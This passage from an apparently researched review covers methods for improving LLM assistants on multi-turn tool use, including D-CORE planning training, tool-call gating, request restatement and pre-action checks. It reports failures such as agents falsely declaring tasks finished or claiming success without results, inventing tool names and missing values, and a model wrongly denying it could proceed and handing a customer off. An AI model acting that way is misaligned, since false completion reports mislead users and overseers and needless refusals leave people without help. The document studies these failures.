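The researchers studied this in Qwen3-8B, which has a separate reasoning stage. They used BFCL v3, a benchmark that checks whether models make the right tool calls, and sampled 20 attempts at each problem. They divided the reasoning into individual thoughts and sorted these into four types: breaking the task down, revising errors, checking results and making deductions. On multi-turn problems, the model revised far more and broke tasks down far less than on mathematics or single-turn problems.

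The researchers classed reasoning as lazy if it was longer than 300 tokens and contained more than three reflections, which they found by searching for keywords. This test is crude, because careful work on a hard problem could also meet both conditions. A more convincing comparison used problems that the model solved in exactly ten of its 20 attempts. In mathematics, most attempts within a range of longer, more reflective reasoning were correct. In multi-turn tool use, correct and incorrect attempts differed little in length or number of reflections, so the extra reasoning didn't seem to help.

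The researchers tested whether planning was the missing step by having the model divide a request into subtasks, then giving it those subtasks one at a time. In their worked example, Qwen3-8B used 1,616 tokens of reasoning on the original request. It used 367, 185 and 247 on the three subtasks, or 799 in total, and got the right answer. Writing the desired pattern directly into the model's reasoning stage reduced the accuracy of its tool calls almost to zero.

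The training builds the habit of planning into the model in two stages:

1. **Self-distillation.** The model sees a problem with its reference solution and divides it into subtasks. It solves each one, and a program joins the pieces into a single chain of reasoning. The researchers then train the model on 40,000 of these examples.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts new problems and earns rewards for correct tool calls. The researchers adjusted this stage because the first had made the model's attempts too similar.

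The standard method, GRPO, learns from the differences between attempts at the same problem. Each attempt has an advantage,

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R is its reward. If every attempt earns the same reward, A is zero and the model learns nothing. In that case, *D-CORE*'s method substitutes a small bonus, min(αH, δ), where H is the model's uncertainty about the next token and α and δ limit the size of the bonus. Uncertain tokens include words such as "but" and "perhaps", so the bonus restores some of the reflection that the first stage removed.

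The table shows how the 8B model's accuracy changed. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and xLAM2-8B is a model of the same size that Salesforce built specifically for tool use.

| Model | BFCL v3, multi-turn | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| With standard reinforcement learning only | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| With self-distillation only | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| With self-distillation and standard reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 45.2% |
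| With both *D-CORE* stages | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| xLAM2-8B | 69.1% | 42.4% |

Most of the multi-turn gain comes from the first stage. The adjusted reinforcement learning does worse than the standard kind on multi-turn problems, but the researchers chose it for its better average across the benchmarks. The specialized xLAM2-8B remains ahead of the study's model on multi-turn problems but scores much lower on ACEBench, with 34.8% against 75.2%. According to the study, neither model's developers trained for that test.

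The rate of errors with lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6% on multi-turn problems. An appendix defines this rate as a share of all answers. If that definition applies here, other errors rose from about 22% to 30%, so they may have replaced some of the lazy ones.

The training slightly lowered accuracy on one category of single-turn problems, from 88.8% to 86.4%. It also took about 200 hours of GPU time, most of it on eight A100 chips running together. That is modest for a company, but a developer who only rents access to a model cannot do this training. The method also depends on good reference solutions. When the model had to divide problems without solutions or examples, training on the results lowered its τ-bench score to 20.3%.

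The BFCL v3 results do not show that the method would help when a traveller in BOULDER asks for a distance, because BFCL v3 checks tool calls, and the model must calculate the distance itself after those calls are finished.

### Reasoning before the visible reply

A separate reasoning stage seems well suited to BOULDER's problems. The model can work out a hotel bill in full during that stage, then send the traveller a friendly, two-sentence reply that gives only the total.

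Kartáč and colleagues object that reasoning is too slow and expensive, an objection that is strongest for voice. At 100 tokens a second, the 1,616 tokens in the *D-CORE* example would mean about 16 seconds of silence on a phone call. But a distance needs only two subtractions and a square root, so a short limit on the reasoning might be enough. A developer could also turn reasoning on only for questions that need a calculation, but the system would then have to recognize those questions.

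Recent results mostly favour reasoning. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long conversations, compared five model families with reasoning on and off. All five did better with it on, with gains ranging from 7.1 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 to 14.0 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. The gains were smallest on problems where the model had to wait before acting.

Reasoning may also affect whether models use their tools. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested agents that operated a computer through its screen, with and without additional tools. The tools raised the success rate of a reasoning model but lowered that of its non-reasoning counterpart. The non-reasoning model never used the spreadsheet tools, invented tool names and more often declared a task finished when it wasn't. Its outputs were six to seven times shorter. These failures closely resemble those of BOULDER's models, which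 also had no reasoning stage.

A model can reason at length and still omit a necessary step. In one example from *D-CORE*, a customer wanted to move a flight to the next day but didn't have the reservation number. Qwen3-8B had already looked up the customer's account, which listed two reservations. In several paragraphs of reasoning, it noted both numbers but repeatedly wrote that it couldn't proceed without a reservation number. It then replied with a capability denial, transferring the customer to a human agent. After the training, the model planned to look up each reservation and started with the first.

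Too much reasoning can even take the place of doing the task. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agents interact less with their environment and succeed less often when they deliberate excessively. Tack and colleagues found that reasoning made almost no difference for GPT-5.1 when the user kept changing the request.

BOULDER's March results don't show how much of the gap a reasoning stage would close or how many tokens it would use. Several of the models have reasoning versions, so a developer could measure both by running those versions on the same 800 problems.

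### Providing a tool for the calculation

Another option is to have a tool do the arithmetic instead of the model. If the developer had provided the distance tool that Gemini sometimes tried to call, the call would probably have returned the right answer.

BOULDER does not test this remedy directly. The closest evidence comes from When2Tool, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues. Its problems include looking up facts, tracing code, and arithmetic ranging from 20 + 20 to multiplying numbers in the billions. Llama 3.3 70B solved about 80% of the problems with tools and 53% without them. However, the model cannot solve many of these problems without a tool, whereas BOULDER's models can already calculate distances.

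Separate tools for distances, fares and train intervals would also lengthen the prompt, and longer lists of tools lowered some models' scores in the ablations. A distance tool might lead a model to decline a question about direction, much as a tool for definite integrals made models worse at indefinite ones. One general tool, such as a calculator or a program that runs code, would cover more questions with a shorter description. In the study by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, a code tool improved accuracy but made the models' explanations less coherent.

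### Requiring a call before an answer

A tool only helps if the model uses it. By default, Llama 3.3 70B made 985 calls on 450 problems with three linked steps, or about two per problem. Sun and colleagues tried telling models that tool use was mandatory:

| Model | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, mandatory | Calls, default | Calls, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4% | 77.8% | 985 | 1,243 |
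| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.2% | 28.8% | 1,180 | 1,438 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 42.4% | 1,005 | 1,288 |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.5% | 88.0% | 1,503 | 1,787 |
| Qwen3 32B | 88.9% | 89.4% | 1,634 | 1,797 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.1% | 76.1% | 1,719 | 2,002 |

All six models made more calls, but only two became much more accurate. Qwen3 4B became less accurate, and most of its calls were evidently unnecessary. When the researchers told it that tools were expensive, it made only 83 calls on the same problems and scored 83.6%.

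Models often make needless tool calls even when no rule requires them to call a tool. On 750 easy single-step problems, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls by default. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly in Soni's test. Requiring a call for every answer would lead to more needless calls, each of which takes time and costs money.

Extra tool calls can also make a correct answer wrong. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, forced a model to answer just before and just after each call. The call left 78.3% of the answers unchanged, corrected 11.8% and made 9.9% wrong, so the net benefit was small. Some calls that changed nothing immediately may have been useful later. A filter that blocked unpromising calls reduced the total from 2.73 to 1.02 calls per task.

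Telling models to call tools less often can make them skip calls they need. On single-step problems, an instruction to treat tools as expensive cut Qwen3 14B's calls by more than half but lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points. The models skipped calls on hard problems as well as easy ones.

Sun and colleagues found a more selective method. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity before it starts to reply, whether it needs a tool. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across the six models, where chance is 0.5. The system then starts the reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and the model continues from there. On single-step problems, this cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. On the three-step problems, it added calls, which raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 62.4%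 to 80.3%.

The method needs access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models don't usually give. It also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on single-step problems by almost ten points. It addresses only the decision to call a tool. In BOULDER, the search has already run, so requiring a tool call would help the traveller only if that tool did the calculation.

### Restating the whole request

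A system could also rewrite the conversation as a single message before the model answers. In BOULDER, using a single message without tools recovered part of the lost score. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, joining the pieces of an instruction back together recovered most of the score lost there.

In both studies, though, the researchers prepared the single message themselves. In a live conversation, another program or model would have to write it, which adds a step to every turn. If that message left out the second double room, the hotel bill would be wrong even if the assistant calculated correctly.

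It is also unclear which messages to keep. *Hy-MultiTurn* compares giving models the full history with giving them only the user's messages. Keeping the assistant's messages helped models remember easily missed constraints in one kind of problem, but removing those messages helped in another because the models stopped building on their own earlier mistakes.

*LedgerAgent* comes closer to a working version. It keeps the facts an agent has observed in a separate record, adds them to the prompt, and checks the record before any call that would change something, such as a booking. This raised agents' success rates across four areas of customer service, especially when they had to succeed on every one of several attempts. But it restates the facts rather than the request, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the record from that of the checks.

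### Checking before the system acts or replies

Pałgan, Wawryszczuk and Chwał report the most striking figures for a change in system design in *Applied Sciences*. In their test, a customer supplies the details for an insurance quotation a few at a time. One version of the assistant has a single tool, while the other has two. The first of these two tools collects and checks the details and reports what is missing, and the second produces the quotation only once the first has approved them.

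The researchers ran each version 1,280 times, with four models and four scripted conversations. The single-tool version succeeded in 74.8% of runs and the two-tool version in 99.4%. Almost a quarter of the improvement came from runs in which the script put pressure on Qwen3.5-122B. The model succeeded in four of 80 such runs with one tool and in all 80 with two.

A run counted as a success if the assistant never requested a quotation too early, invented a missing value or submitted details that differed from the approved ones. These errors are failures to wait or ask, as in MultiVerse, rather than to calculate. The second tool's lock also blocks early quotations by design, so part of the improvement is weak evidence about the models. The result is good evidence for checking inputs before an action, but it doesn't show that a similar check would stop an assistant from guessing a distance.

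Another system called *ToolGate*, unrelated to the one for images, also checks the result after each call. Each tool runs only if a set condition holds, and the system accepts its result only if it meets a second condition. This keeps bad results out of the system's record, but the model can still write its reply without using a good result.

To catch that, the system has to check the reply itself, as Liu's does by repeating the calculation. But for BOULDER's problems, a program that can recalculate the distance could have supplied it in the first place. The check is more useful for answers that combine several results in ways a developer can verify but can't easily turn into one tool.

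To catch non-answers with less computation, a live system could run BOULDER's parser on each reply before sending it, and ask the assistant to try again if the parser found no distance or price. This would add one short model call to each question, plus a second attempt when the first failed. The check would catch Gemini's apology and Qwen3 30B's "successfully calculated", but not "1.5 miles", and the second attempt might well be a guess.
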